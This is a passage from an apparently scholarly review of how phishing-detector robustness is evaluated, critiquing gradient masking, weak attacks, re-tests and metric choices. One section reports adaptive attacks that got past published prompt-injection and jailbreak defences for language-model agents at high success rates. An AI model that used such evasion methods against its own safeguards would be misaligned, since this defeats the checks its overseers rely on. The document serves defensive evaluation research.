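For example, suppose a detector gives each page a score between 0 and 1 and flags it at 0.5 or above. The developers add a step that rounds every score to 0 or 1. This changes no verdicts, so every page that evaded the old detector also evades the new one. But the rounded score is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero and a gradient attack fails. The developers could discover that rounding adds no protection by running the attack on the unrounded detector and submitting the resulting pages to the rounded one.

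A decision tree's output changes only when a feature crosses a threshold, so its scores are flat between thresholds. If a gradient attack fails on a random forest, that is therefore no evidence that the forest is robust. Montaruli and colleagues reduced the recall of their random forests to zero with an attack that tries edits and compares scores without using gradients. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner warned about this kind of false assurance in 2018, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

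Finally, the test may cover only one component of a system. Testing only PhishIntention's logo recogniser, for example, would not show how the system handles a page that keeps its logo but disguises its login form. Such a test may also understate the defence, since another component may catch a page that fools the logo recogniser. To find out what reaches a victim, researchers have to attack the whole system.

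### When to stop looking

Developers also decide when they have tested enough. They improve the defence when an attack defeats it, but when an attack fails, they have a result to publish and little reason to check whether they ran the attack properly.

Suppose ten teams each invent a defence that does nothing, and each tests it with an attack that fails one time in five because it is poorly configured. On average, eight teams see their defence fail and keep working, while the other two publish. Readers then see two defences that appear robust, although nobody has been dishonest.

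None of the studies discussed here measures how often this happens, but the incentive is clear. Nasr and colleagues recommend that developers try as hard as they can to break their own defence, and not take a failed attempt as proof that it is robust.

### Three phishing defences and their tests

In *Mitigating Adversarial Gray-Box Attacks Against Phishing Detectors*, Apruzzese and Subrahmanian (2022) designed both a defence and the ten attacks they tested it with. The defence combines randomly chosen features of a web page through operations such as sines, logarithms and multiplication, and the classifier receives only the 20 resulting numbers. A phisher who shortens a URL therefore changes several of these numbers in ways that are hard to predict. The attacks shorten the URL, add links within the site, do both, or alter between 10% and 70% of the original features.

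Apruzzese and Subrahmanian claim that the defence makes detectors more robust to these attacks, but say it does not cover every gray-box attack or make a detector immune. They tested 13 types of classifier on four datasets, and most did better with the defence. On one dataset, shortening the URL and adding links reduced the best undefended classifier's recall to zero, while the defended version caught more than 40% of the phishing pages. On DeltaPhish, however, adding links barely affected the best undefended classifier but let half of the phishing pages past the defended one, and they advise against using the defence there.

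Even for the attacks they chose, they reported average detection rather than the worst case. They repeated each of the seven feature-altering attacks ten times with different features and averaged the results. If a page escapes in three of the ten trials, the average counts it as 70% detected, whereas the worst-case formula counts it as missed. The average is a fair estimate of detection against a phisher who makes one blind attempt, but it overstates detection against one who can try ten versions.

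The results also suggest that these attacks were weak. On the UCI dataset, the undefended classifiers lost 50% of their recall on average when the attack altered 40% of the features, but only 35% when it altered 70%. A phisher who can alter more features can always leave the extra ones alone, so a well-chosen attack would not have become less effective. At 70%, the attack even raised one classifier's recall by almost three quarters. Apruzzese and Subrahmanian attribute such increases to poor training, but a phisher who could check the result would not make those changes.

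The improvements were statistically significant on all four datasets, so chance is unlikely to explain the pattern across these classifiers and attacks. But a significance test on ten chosen attacks can't be extended to other attacks. Apruzzese and Subrahmanian also say their defence is by definition hard to reverse-engineer. Their experiments did not test this, because none of their attackers queried the defended detector or knew how it combined the features.

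Gao, Samtani and Shah (2025), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Phishing Website Detectors*, applied an existing attack, by Montaruli and colleagues, to a neural network that takes HTML as input. As a second check, they added an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and tries to reconstruct it, which works well only for inputs that resemble its training data.

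They trained the autoencoder on 1,928 phishing pages that the attack had altered to evade the original detector. When the original detector accepts a page, the autoencoder tries to reconstruct it. A small error suggests that the page resembles the altered phishing pages, so the system flags it. If the error is large, the system accepts the page as legitimate. The test used 2,000 phishing pages and 2,000 legitimate sites:

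| Detector | Phishing caught before attack | Of these, evaded after attack | Recall under attack | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,920 | 461 | 73.0% | 20.0% |
| With autoencoder | 1,921 | 147 | 88.7% | 20.8% |

The attack had access to the combined system's score, so this test is stronger than one that reuses old altered pages. It supports the claim that the autoencoder prevents about two thirds of the evasions this attack produces. But the attack uses the same 16 kinds of edit that produced the training pages. A page altered in some other way may be hard to reconstruct, and the system treats pages it reconstructs badly as legitimate, so the autoencoder could be least useful against new attacks. Gao and colleagues expect their approach to work with other detectors, but they tested it on only one.

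They also compared the autoencoder with retraining the original detector on the altered pages, and found that more pages evaded the retrained detector. However, the retrained detector flagged only 13.9% of legitimate sites, against about 21% for the autoencoder, so it was less inclined to flag pages of any kind. Lowering its threshold to match the autoencoder's false positive rate would have made the comparison fairer and might have narrowed the gap. All these rates would be far too high for everyday use.

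Chiper and Ionescu (2025), in *Every Character Counts*, tested three neural networks that read emails one character at a time. Their attack is based on DeepWordBug and swaps, replaces, deletes or inserts characters in phishing emails. In the test, it could change up to 10% of an email's characters. For the defence, they copied 40% of the phishing emails in the training set, altered up to 20% of the characters in each copy in the same way, and added the copies to the training data.

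Chiper and Ionescu's best model had an accuracy of 97.7% on ordinary mail and 96.0% under attack. After training on altered emails, its accuracy under attack rose to 98.6%. They conclude that this training substantially improves robustness. It did improve the result on this test, but the attack had lowered the original model's accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points.

The trained model did better under attack than the original did without one, which is odd. This is probably because only phishing emails contained the artificial errors, in both training and testing, so the model could learn that scrambled characters are a sign of phishing. That rule would help against this attack but not against a phisher who rewrites sentences with perfect spelling, and it might flag a customer who types badly. To check, the researchers would need to add the same errors to legitimate emails. They also give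 no results for the trained models on unaltered phishing, so readers can't tell whether the training made the models worse at detecting it.

Another model's results are inconsistent. Under attack, its F1 score rose from 74.0% to 75.6% while its accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.3%. The 93.7% accuracy on ordinary mail also conflicts with the 75.8% recall in the same row. That recall is an average over the two classes, weighted by their size, which always equals accuracy when both are calculated from the same predictions. At least one of the figures must be wrong or come from different data, so they are weak evidence of how the attack affected this model.

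Chiper and Ionescu released their code and data, which makes it easier for others to try different changes.

### Twelve defences under stronger attack

The clearest evidence of how large the gap can be comes from outside phishing detection. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences for language models, some designed to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to obtain harmful material from a model. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

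Four of the 12 defences are filters that label text as safe or malicious, so they resemble email filters. Most of the four are fine-tuned versions of BERT, the language model that Chen and colleagues used for their spam filters. Nasr and colleagues attacked them with a search in which one language model proposes a malicious text, the defended system responds, and a second model rates the result. The search keeps the promising texts and the first model writes improved versions of them, for up to 800 queries.

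The following results are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model, working as an agent that uses tools such as email and calendars. The fixed attack is a standard text that comes with the benchmark, and the second column gives the share of ordinary tasks that the agent still completes:

| Defence | Tasks completed | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive search | Median queries when successful |
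|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Protect AI (filter) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor (filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON (compares two runs of the agent) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |

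On the fixed attack, PIGuard and MELON look perfect. Under the adaptive search, PIGuard still prevents some attacks, but the agent completes only about half as many ordinary tasks as it does without a defence. With another model, GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded even without a defence, so it could not have shown whether any defence helped. The adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time against the same undefended model.

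Human attackers, as a group, did better than the automated search. More than 500 people took part in a contest with $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. If Nasr and colleagues had used only the automated search, they too would have overestimated the robustness of these systems.

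These rates don't carry over directly to phishing detectors. Both kinds of attacker have to get past a filter, but the attacker in these experiments also has to make a language model carry out an instruction, whereas a phisher has to deceive a person. Nasr and colleagues selected well-known defences instead of a random sample, and they warn that the figures may not be comparable between defences. They also left out systems that plan their actions before reading untrusted text, because the attack was bound to fail in most of the scenarios. The results show that tests with weak attacks can be badly wrong, but they don't show that every defence is useless.

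Researchers working on image classifiers learned earlier that each defence must be tested with attacks designed against it. Carlini and colleagues (2019) and Tramèr and colleagues (2020) are standard references for this principle. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of testing its own models, cites both and reports that small changes to an attack can defeat many defences that do well on a fixed set of attacks. Nasr and colleagues think that tests of language-model defences are now worse than tests of image classifiers were a decade ago.

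### What the developers can reply

Developers are often in the best position to find weaknesses in their own defence, as Nasr and colleagues acknowledge. Their attack on MELON shows how much inside knowledge can help. With another model, Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without details of how MELON works and 95% of the time with them. Developers can also test their own work seriously, as Shi and colleagues do by continuously running adaptive attacks against successive versions of Gemini. But knowing a defence well makes a test stronger only if the developers use that knowledge to attack it.

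Developers can also point out that somebody has to run the first test, and that outsiders can't attack a defence they haven't heard of. This is a good reason to publish developers' own results, as long as readers treat them as upper limits on robustness until others try new attacks, as they later did with WhiteNet, PhishIntention and DynaPhish. Readers can be less cautious when a defence fails its developer's own test, because one successful, realistic attack is enough to reveal a weakness. Apruzzese and Subrahmanian's finding that their defence backfired on DeltaPhish is therefore more conclusive than their successes.

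The last reply is that worst-case attackers may be unrealistic. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how hard it is to break. Shi and colleagues recommend focusing on the attacks that real adversaries would find most attractive. Developers can reasonably exclude attacks that no phisher would attempt, provided they state this in the threat model.

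This makes A in the formula smaller, but the developer still has to look for the worst attack within it. Even among edits that take little effort and no queries, Yuan and colleagues' hidden content did far more damage than the edits tested before it.

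## What happened when other researchers re-tested published detectors?

Several research teams have attacked phishing-page detectors built by others, and the detectors usually performed much worse than in their developers' own tests. The size of the gap is harder to establish, because some teams changed the detector or its data as well as the attack, and because a detector can also fail on new pages that nobody has altered to evade it.

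### A rebuilt copy of WhiteNet

WhiteNet recognises imitation pages from their screenshots. A neural network converts each screenshot into a vector, and the detector finds the stored screenshot with the closest vector. The developers trained the network on triplets (two screenshots of one website and one of another), so that it learned to produce similar vectors for pages from the same site.

They tested it with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel value by the same small amount:

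x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original screenshot, L is the network's error on it, ∇ₓL is the gradient of that error, and ε limits the change to the screenshot. The method takes only one step, so it is among the weaker white-box attacks.

Panum and colleagues were suspicious of the results because neural networks usually do much worse under this kind of attack. They had no code to run, so they built a copy of WhiteNet and trained it on 37,043 websites from 2,449 domains. The table gives the share of screenshots that each version matched to the right website:

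| Version | Unaltered | ε = 0.005 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhiteNet, as reported | 81.0% | 72.8% | 62.5% |
| Copy | 87.8% | 30.0% | 24.6% |
| WhiteNet after adversarial training, as reported | 81.0% | 79.0% | 73.1% |
| Copy after adversarial training | 90.3% | 33.3% | 30.8% |

The copy did better than the original on unaltered screenshots but far worse on altered ones. Adversarial training, in which the network also learns from altered examples, helped only a little.

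Panum and colleagues think their attack was stronger. The error L depends on which triplets the attacker uses to calculate it, and Panum and colleagues used larger batches, which probably gave a more useful gradient. They conclude that the published figures do not represent WhiteNet's actual robustness.

That may well be right, but the experiment changed both the attack and the training data. The dataset for VisualPhishNet, the later name for WhiteNet, covers 155 brands, according to *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*. A copy that must distinguish 2,449 domains probably has more close matches for each page, so a smaller change could produce a wrong match. But having more close matches should also have made the copy less accurate on unaltered pages, where it did well.

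Running the developers' attack on the copy would help to separate the two explanations. If the copy still matched about 60% of the pages, the stronger attack would explain most of the gap. If it fell to about 25%, the copy would be more fragile than the original. Panum and colleagues published their code, so other researchers could run this test. For now, their result is good evidence that a network of this design can be fragile, but weaker evidence about the network the developers tested.

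Panum and colleagues tested the similarity measure of an older detection method by increasing the colour saturation of a popular website's image by 1%, which requires no attack algorithm. The measure compares the bytes of two page images and gives a value between 0 and 1. The change lowered the image's similarity to the original by about 0.96. They did not test a complete detector, but one that relies on this measure would no longer recognise the page.

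### PhishIntention and DynaPhish

In *Evaluating Robustness of Reference-based Phishing Detectors*, Roh, Jeon and colleagues (2025) tested two more recent systems. They had the developers' published code and data, so there is less doubt about whether the versions they tested matched the originals.

DynaPhish, which builds on PhishIntention, first uses an object detector to find the logos, input fields and buttons in a screenshot of the page. A second model then analyzes the logo's shape and text and compares the result with 3,061 stored logos, before the usual check of the page's domain.

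If there is no match, DynaPhish searches the web for the brand and adds what it finds to its list. It can also test how the page behaves. If a third model classifies the page as one that requests login details, DynaPhish submits made-up ones. A real site should reject them, so a page that accepts them is probably phishing.

Roh and colleagues reviewed the robustness tests in four earlier papers and found three recurring faults:

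| Detector | Defence that hides gradients | Weak attacks | No attack on the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualPhishNet | No | Yes | No |
| Phishpedia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PhishIntention | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DynaPhish | Yes | No | Yes |

One of the weak attacks, against PhishIntention's object detector, contained a programming error. The program kept a list of objects still to be disguised and dropped each one once the detector no longer found it. Later changes to the image could make the object detectable again, but the program didn't correct for this. Roh and colleagues noticed that the detector often gave its normal output when they fed it the finished images. With a corrected program, they found no robustness where the original test had found some.

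The defence that hid the gradients was a rounding step. Many neural networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The developers of Phishpedia, PhishIntention and DynaPhish replaced it with a stepped version:

f(x) = max(0, α⌈x/α⌉),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to the next whole number. If α is 0.1, inputs of 0.31 and 0.39 both give 0.4. Because the function is flat between the steps, this is a case of gradient masking. The network still responds to changes in the image, since an input of 0.41 gives 0.5.

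Roh and colleagues therefore used the ordinary ReLU to work out the direction of the attack and tested the resulting images on the network with rounding. For the logo and login models, they limited the change to 16 of the 255 brightness levels. The results for each component were:

| Component | What counts as a failure | Without attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detector | Finds no objects | 0% | 95.6% |
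| Logo model | Matches no brand | 12.7% | 87.9% |
| Login-page model | Does not recognise a login page | 0.4% | 84.1% |

The original studies had reported an attack success rate of about 0% with the rounding in place. Against the object detector, the success rate also rose with the number of attempts, from 47.6% of screenshots after 100 rounds to 94.8% after 400.

### From one component to the whole system

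Roh and colleagues also attacked DynaPhish as a whole. They placed an altered layer over the screenshot and accounted for the resizing that the detector performs on each image:

| Attack on DynaPhish | Phishing pages | Recall without attack | Recall under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide all objects from the object detector | 5,000 | 76% | 3% |
| Fool the logo and login models | 2,000 | 78% | 33% |
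| Cover half the logo's width | 1,963 | 79% | 48% |
| Cover half the logo's height | 1,963 | 79% | 74% |
| Cover a sixth of the logo | 1,963 | 79% | 78% |

The attack on the object detector did the most damage because the other models depend on its output. The login-page model, for example, relies mainly on the positions of the objects. When Roh and colleagues placed only the outlines of the logo, form and button on a blank image, the model still classified it as a login page. Of 384 login pages, the model recognised 376 without the attack, 144 when the attack hid the input fields and buttons, and none when it hid all objects.

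DynaPhish's web search raised recall only from 12% to 16% in a test of the logo attack. One reason for the small gain is that the search sometimes returns the wrong logo. For one small bank, it returned the logo of a large company that was holding an event with the bank, and DynaPhish stored that logo as the bank's own.

The reported success rate of the attack on the logo and login models is 67.3%, but this includes pages that DynaPhish missed even in their original form. DynaPhish caught 1,554 of the 2,000 pages without the attack and 654 with it. The attack therefore made it miss at least 900 (58%) of the 1,554 pages it had caught. For the attack that hid all objects, the equivalent figure is at least 95%.

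These results apply mainly to an attacker who can study the relevant models. Covering part of a logo requires no such knowledge, but it had a large effect only when it hid half the logo's width. Roh and colleagues also allow changes that a visitor could see, reasoning that the attacker could remove the altered layer after the detector takes its screenshot. They did not test this on people, so we cannot tell from their recall figures how many of the pages would still deceive a victim.

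Roh and colleagues had to leave two of DynaPhish's steps out of the test because the phishing sites were offline. DynaPhish normally clicks on buttons and links to look for a login form if the page has none, and it checks whether the site accepts made-up login details. The researchers used only pages that already had login forms and assumed that the check on login details would always expose the fraud. They call their estimate of attack success conservative. The assumption about login details does favour the detector, but leaving out the clicks may favour the attacker. If the login-page model failed to recognise an altered page, DynaPhish running on a live site could click through to another page that the attacker had not altered.

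Roh and colleagues also tried a simple countermeasure, blurring each image slightly before the object detector examined it. This reduced the share of attacked screenshots in which the detector found no objects from 95.6% to 0.3%. But its accuracy at finding and labelling objects was still well below normal. On a standard scale from 0 to 100, it scored 34.4 on attacked screenshots with the blur, compared with 56.8 on unaltered screenshots without it. Blurring the unaltered screenshots lowered their score only slightly, to 53.3.

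For the logo model, blurring raised the share of attacked logos that led to a phishing verdict from 1.5% to 72.9%. Roh and colleagues compare this with the model's normal recall of 87.3%, a gap of about 14 points. But they tested 25,753 logos, exactly the number of pages that the model had caught before the attack. If these were the same pages, the model's recall on them before the attack was 100%, and the gap is about 27 points.

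The 1.5% is also hard to reconcile with the main experiment. It represents 383 logos, but the model caught 3,486 pages under attack in that experiment. Both counts can be right only if the attack caused the model to catch all 3,103 pages with logos that it had originally missed, so at least one count is probably wrong.

A bigger limitation is that Roh and colleagues report no attack that took the blur into account. They adapted their attack to the detector's resizing of images, and an attacker could adapt to blurring in the same way. Their test of blurring therefore has the same weakness as some of the tests they criticise. They also suggest that brands adopt plainer logos. The attack failed more often on logos with clear lettering, small symbols and a plain background, but they found this by inspecting examples, not by redesigning a logo and testing it.

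### Failure without an attack

A detector that misses new phishing pages isn't necessarily easy to evade. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (final version 2025), Ji and colleagues tested ordinary performance and performance under attack separately.

Their 451,514 phishing pages date from July 2021 to July 2023. To make the comparison fair, they gave the detectors the same information about brands and retrained those that needed it. They measured false positives on monthly snapshots of 100 legitimate websites, 2,500 in all. The following results are for the original reference list, before they added newer logos and screenshots:

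| Detector | What it compares | Recall, brands on its list | Recall, all brands | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhishIntention | Logos | 65.6% | 52.2% | 0% |
| Phishpedia | Logos | 74.5% | 61.0% | 16.2% |
| Involution | Logos | 81.3% | 64.0% | 4.0% |
| PhishZoo | Logos with whole screenshots | 77.2% | 78.2% | 93.9% |
| VisualPhishNet | Screenshots | 39.1% | 40.1% | 13.5% |
| EMD | Screenshots | 30.6% | 29.5% | 26.4% |

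PhishZoo has the highest recall on the full collection because it flags nearly everything. The 2024 preprint described both PhishZoo and PhishIntention as maintaining high accuracy, but the final version no longer supports that judgement.

Much of the shortfall comes from gaps in the reference list rather than from evasion. When Ji and colleagues added about 100 newer logos to the list, Phishpedia's recall on the listed brands rose from 74.5% to 88.0%. Phishpedia also misses pages that imitate brands not on the list, which a phisher can exploit without altering anything.

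PhishIntention's low recall is partly a design choice, since it only reports pages that ask for login details. In a smaller sample of 4,190 pages, 2,035 asked for login details, and PhishIntention flagged a similar number, 2,056. DynaPhish flagged only 923, partly because it ignores search results whose titles contain forbidden words. This rule affected 44% of the pages.

This caution did keep false positive rates low, as the developers had claimed. Neither PhishIntention nor DynaPhish raised a false alarm on the 2,500 snapshots. But the snapshots were not independent trials, because each of the 100 sites supplied 25 of them, and only 14 of the sites belonged to brands on the list. In a harder test on the genuine pages of 110 imitated brands, both detectors wrongly flagged three.

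Ji and colleagues then examined 6,000 phishing pages that the detectors had missed, 1,000 for each of six detectors. Among Phishpedia's misses, 194 showed an outdated logo, 157 had a changed logo background and 88 had no logo. Some of these pages may be deliberate evasion, but a phisher who copies an old logo may just be careless. Many other missed logos scored slightly below the threshold for a match. Ji and colleagues suggest that phishers may be tuning their logos to stay below it, though ordinary variation between logos could produce the same pattern.

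### The same detectors on altered pages

For the test under attack, Ji and colleagues started with the genuine pages of 110 brands and paired them with look-alike web addresses. They then altered the logos. The table gives the share of the resulting pages that two of the detectors flagged:

| Change to the logo | PhishIntention | Phishpedia |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.9% | 67.7% |
| Scaled | 23.2% | 68.7% |
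| Different font | 13.2% | 34.7% |
| Capitals changed | 11.1% | 35.6% |
| Blurred | 9.2% | 32.2% |
| Different colours | 12.3% | 17.9% |
| Removed | 0.8% | 11.4% |
| Small calculated changes to pixels | 21.0% | 58.8% |

Small differences between the rows mean little, because the rows do not all cover the same brands (a logo without text has no font to change). But recolouring the logo cut Phishpedia's detection by about three quarters. An attacker could do this in any image editor, without knowing anything about the detector.

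Both detectors also missed many pages with unaltered logos. They can mistake a look-alike address for the brand's own domain when it keeps the brand's name and changes only the ending. An attacker can exploit this weakness, but it lies in the address check, not in logo recognition.

The last row of the table seems to contradict Roh and colleagues. Calculated pixel changes barely affected PhishIntention here, but they defeated its logo model almost completely in Roh and colleagues' re-test. This is probably because Ji and colleagues calculated the changes on one model and applied them to the others, whereas Roh and colleagues calculated them on the model they were attacking. Someone who read only the Ji study might think PhishIntention is fairly resistant to such changes.

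Ji and colleagues themselves checked 500 of the altered page images to make sure that the changes were not easily recognisable. They did not ask users whether the pages would deceive them, which would have been a stronger safeguard, particularly where logos had disappeared entirely.

### Google's page classifier

Researchers can extract Google Chrome's phishing classifier because it runs on the user's computer. Chrome first checks a page's address against a blocklist. It then uses one model to score the page's address and content, and another to score a scaled-down screenshot of the page.

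In *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (2023), Miao, Feng and colleagues attacked the screenshot model. They altered 135 real phishing pages that the model had recognised, and it recognised none of them afterwards. The altered pages still worked, and each took an average of 10.7 minutes to prepare on an ordinary computer.

Miao and colleagues tested whether people would notice the changes by showing 23 computer science students a mix of original and altered pages for five seconds each. The students, who knew to look for alterations, correctly pointed out the changes on 34.0% of the altered pages but also reported changes on 33.1% of the originals, so they could hardly tell the two apart.

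Google had made no public claim about the model's robustness, so this was a first test, not a failed replication. The 100% success rate covers only pages that the model recognised before the attack and does not measure the model's recall on phishing in general.

In *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing*, Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues (2024) tested Chrome on unaltered phishing pages. In May 2020 they visited 300 pages from PhishTank. Chrome's classifier examined only 66% of them and flagged 14% of those, or about 28 pages. When they compared six Chrome versions on 100 pages each, the detection rate for the same month was even lower, at 4%.

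When Chrome never examined a page, it was most often because the model had failed to load. In other cases, Chrome gave up because it couldn't extract the page's features within its half-second limit. A phisher could exploit this limit however good the classifier is, so testing the extracted model alone would overestimate users' protection.

Pourmohamad and colleagues reported their findings to Google in February 2021. The Chrome team agreed and said it was working on improvements. A repeat test in July 2021 found the same problems.

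By April 2023, Chrome had added the screenshot model and the results were better. Pourmohamad and colleagues set up harmless imitation phishing sites and visited them in Chrome without reporting them to Google. In 2020, Google had blocklisted almost no unreported test sites. This time, of the sites that did not hide from scanners, Google blocklisted 10% within an hour and 51% within a week. Google still failed to block pages that did not show a login form.

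This is a rare case in which outsiders tested a commercial detector, the company replied and the researchers came back to check. Recall improved on unaltered pages, but Miao and colleagues published their attack on the screenshot model later that year, so the improvement had not made the model robust.

### Email, and results that favour the detector

All of these re-tests concern web pages. Sabir, Babar and Gaire did similar work on detectors that read only a page's address and also found weaknesses (*An Evasion Attack against ML-based Phishing URL Detectors*, 2020).

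The evidence on email is thinner. Panum and colleagues rebuilt neither of the two email methods they assessed. Hotoğlu and colleagues attacked spam filters, as did Chen and colleagues, but both groups trained the filters themselves. Their results show how certain types of classifier behave, but neither group checked a robustness figure that somebody else had published. Chiper and Ionescu's email classifier is an obvious candidate for such a check because its code and data are public.

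Favourable results on robustness are also scarce in this work. The nearest is the doubtful conclusion by Apruzzese and colleagues that one of their random forests withstood low-effort edits, but they had built that detector for the experiment. Researchers may also be less inclined to write up a re-test that confirms the developers' results. We therefore can't estimate from the failures described here what share of published robustness claims would hold up if re-tested.

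## Why can two published robustness figures seldom be compared?

Suppose a detector catches 900 of 1,000 phishing emails before an attack and 600 of them afterwards, and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate mail throughout. Its developers could truthfully publish any of these figures:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall under attack | 600 / 1,000 | 60% |
| Fall in recall | 90% − 60% | 30 points |
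| Attack success among emails first caught | 300 / 900 | 33% |
| Evasion among all phishing emails | 400 / 1,000 | 40% |
| Accuracy with 1,000 legitimate emails | (600 + 990) / 2,000 | 79.5% |
| Accuracy with 9,000 legitimate emails | (600 + 8,910) / 10,000 | 95.1% |

With 1,000 legitimate emails in the test set, the attack lowers accuracy by 15 points, from 94.5% to 79.5%. With 9,000, it lowers accuracy by only 3 points, from 98.1% to 95.1%, although the detector misses the same 400 phishing emails in both cases.

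If a study gives recall before the attack (r₀) and under attack (r₁), readers can work out the other figures for phishing. Attack success among emails first caught is (r₀ − r₁) / r₀, and overall evasion is 1 − r₁, as long as emails missed before the attack stay missed. The attack success rate alone can mislead. A second detector that catches 600 emails before the attack and 450 under attack has an attack success rate of 25%, which looks better than the first detector's 33%, but it lets 150 more phishing emails through.

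Kulal and colleagues reported several such measures for one test. They ran DeepWordBug, the character-altering attack, on 498 phishing emails. Their logistic regression classifier missed 55 of these before the attack. Of the remaining 443, the attack got 431 past the classifier and failed on 12. The classifier's accuracy under attack was therefore 2.4%, and the attack success rate was 97.3%. They also reported a "post-attack accuracy" of 94.2%, the share of the 431 evading emails that the classifier caught after spelling correction and other cleaning of the text.

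Accuracy under attack and post-attack accuracy can rank classifiers in opposite orders. Of the five classifiers that Kulal and colleagues tested this way, logistic regression had the lowest accuracy under attack and the highest post-attack accuracy. They call it the most resilient. A classifier that compares each email with its nearest neighbours in the training data had the highest accuracy under attack (29.9%) and the lowest post-attack accuracy (46.7%). It had caught only 48% of the phishing before the attack.

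The success rate also depends on whether it counts items the classifier had already misclassified and altered versions an attacker could not use. Sabir, Babar and colleagues (2020) ran DeepWordBug against a neural network, using the addresses of often-imitated brands, in *Reliability and Robustness analysis of Machine Learning based Phishing URL Detectors*, a later version of their work on URLs. The attack skipped 78.8% of the addresses because the network had already misclassified them, and changed the verdict on all the others. It therefore succeeded on 100% of attempts but 21% of all addresses. Only 1% of the addresses yielded an altered version that was valid and still resembled the brand's.

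### Thresholds

Even when two studies report recall under attack, they may have set their detectors' thresholds differently. For example, a detector's scores for legitimate emails might follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its scores for phishing might follow the same curve around an average of 3.6, with an attack lowering each phishing score by 1.

| False positive rate | Threshold | Recall before attack | Recall under attack |
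|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 90% | 61% |
| 10% | 1.28 | 99% | 91% |

The detector and the attack are the same in both rows, but recall falls by 29 points in one and 8 in the other. Published tests differ even more in their false positive rates. Montaruli and colleagues measured recall at a false positive rate of 1%, while the autoencoder system that Gao, Samtani and Shah tested flagged 20.8% of legitimate sites.

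Agreeing on a false positive rate of 1% would not make figures comparable, because a threshold that gives 1% on one collection of mail may give a very different rate on another. In *CyberCane*, Hakim, Afzal and colleagues (2026) set thresholds to flag 1% of the legitimate mail in older public collections. With the same thresholds, the classifiers flagged between 20.2% and 22.9% of the legitimate mail in DataPhish 2025, a newer collection of emails written by people and language models. A hospital that receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day would get about 2,000 false alarms instead of 100. Even a threshold above the score of every legitimate email in the calibration data gave a false positive rate of 8.9% on DataPhish.

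When Hakim and colleagues chose new thresholds on the new mail, the classifiers' scores still separated phishing from legitimate messages well. The problem was applying a threshold set on one organisation's ordinary mail to another's. Their own detector scores emails only by fixed rules and similarity to known phishing, so legitimate mail affects only the threshold. It came closer to the target but still flagged 5.4%.

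Two teams may both report recall at a 1% false positive rate, even though one set its threshold on the mail used in the attack test and the other on older mail. The second team's detector could be flagging twenty times as much legitimate mail as the first team's, which would make it look more robust.

### Base rates

A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate sounds accurate. If one email in 1,000 is phishing, then 100,000 emails include 100 phishing emails, of which the detector catches 90. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 legitimate emails. Its precision is therefore 90 / 1,089, or about 8%. In general,

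precision = rπ / [rπ + f(1 − π)],

where r is recall, f is the false positive rate and π is the base rate.

In a test with equal numbers of phishing and legitimate emails, the same detector has a precision of 98.9%. If an attack then lowers its recall to 60%, precision falls only to 98.4%, so reporting precision on balanced data would make a serious attack look harmless. According to Dalton and colleagues, Phishpedia and several other page detectors were tested on balanced data. In Dalton and colleagues' own benchmark, the best model's precision at 90% recall was 15.6% when one page in 1,000 was phishing.

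Researchers sometimes use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) to avoid the faults of accuracy. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and about 0 for one that guesses. But it too depends on the base rate, as this form of its definition makes clear:

MCC = (r − f) √[π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q))],

where q is the share of all items that the classifier flags.

This affects the main result of Sabir and colleagues. They rebuilt 50 URL detectors from descriptions or published code and trained them on equal numbers of phishing and legitimate addresses. For the attack test, they used a program to alter the domain, path or ending of legitimate addresses to make deceptive ones, without querying any detector. The detectors' median MCC was 0.92 on ordinary URLs and 0.02 on this static attack set.

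However, more than 99% of the addresses in the attack test were deceptive. A detector with 96% recall and a 4% false positive rate has an MCC of 0.92 on balanced data but 0.38 on a test with that mix. The change in base rate alone could therefore account for much of the reported fall.

The detectors did perform badly. For the one with the best original score, recall fell from 98.6% to 60.6% and the false positive rate rose from 1.3% to 46.6%. On balanced data, the new rates would give an MCC of 0.14, but the published figure is 0.025. False positives rose even though the legitimate URLs in the test were unaltered. Those URLs belonged to pages with forms on heavily imitated sites, and the detectors had learned to associate words such as "login" with phishing.

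Accuracy would have been an even worse measure. One detector flagged every address in the attack test, including the legitimate ones, and its accuracy rose from 88.9% to 99.2%.

### Training data that resemble the test

Researchers often split a collection at random into training and test items. If it contains several copies of one phishing campaign, some copies end up in each set, and the detector can recognise test items from its training. Splitting by date usually reduces this overlap but also makes the test harder in another way, because the detector has to classify items newer than those it was trained on.

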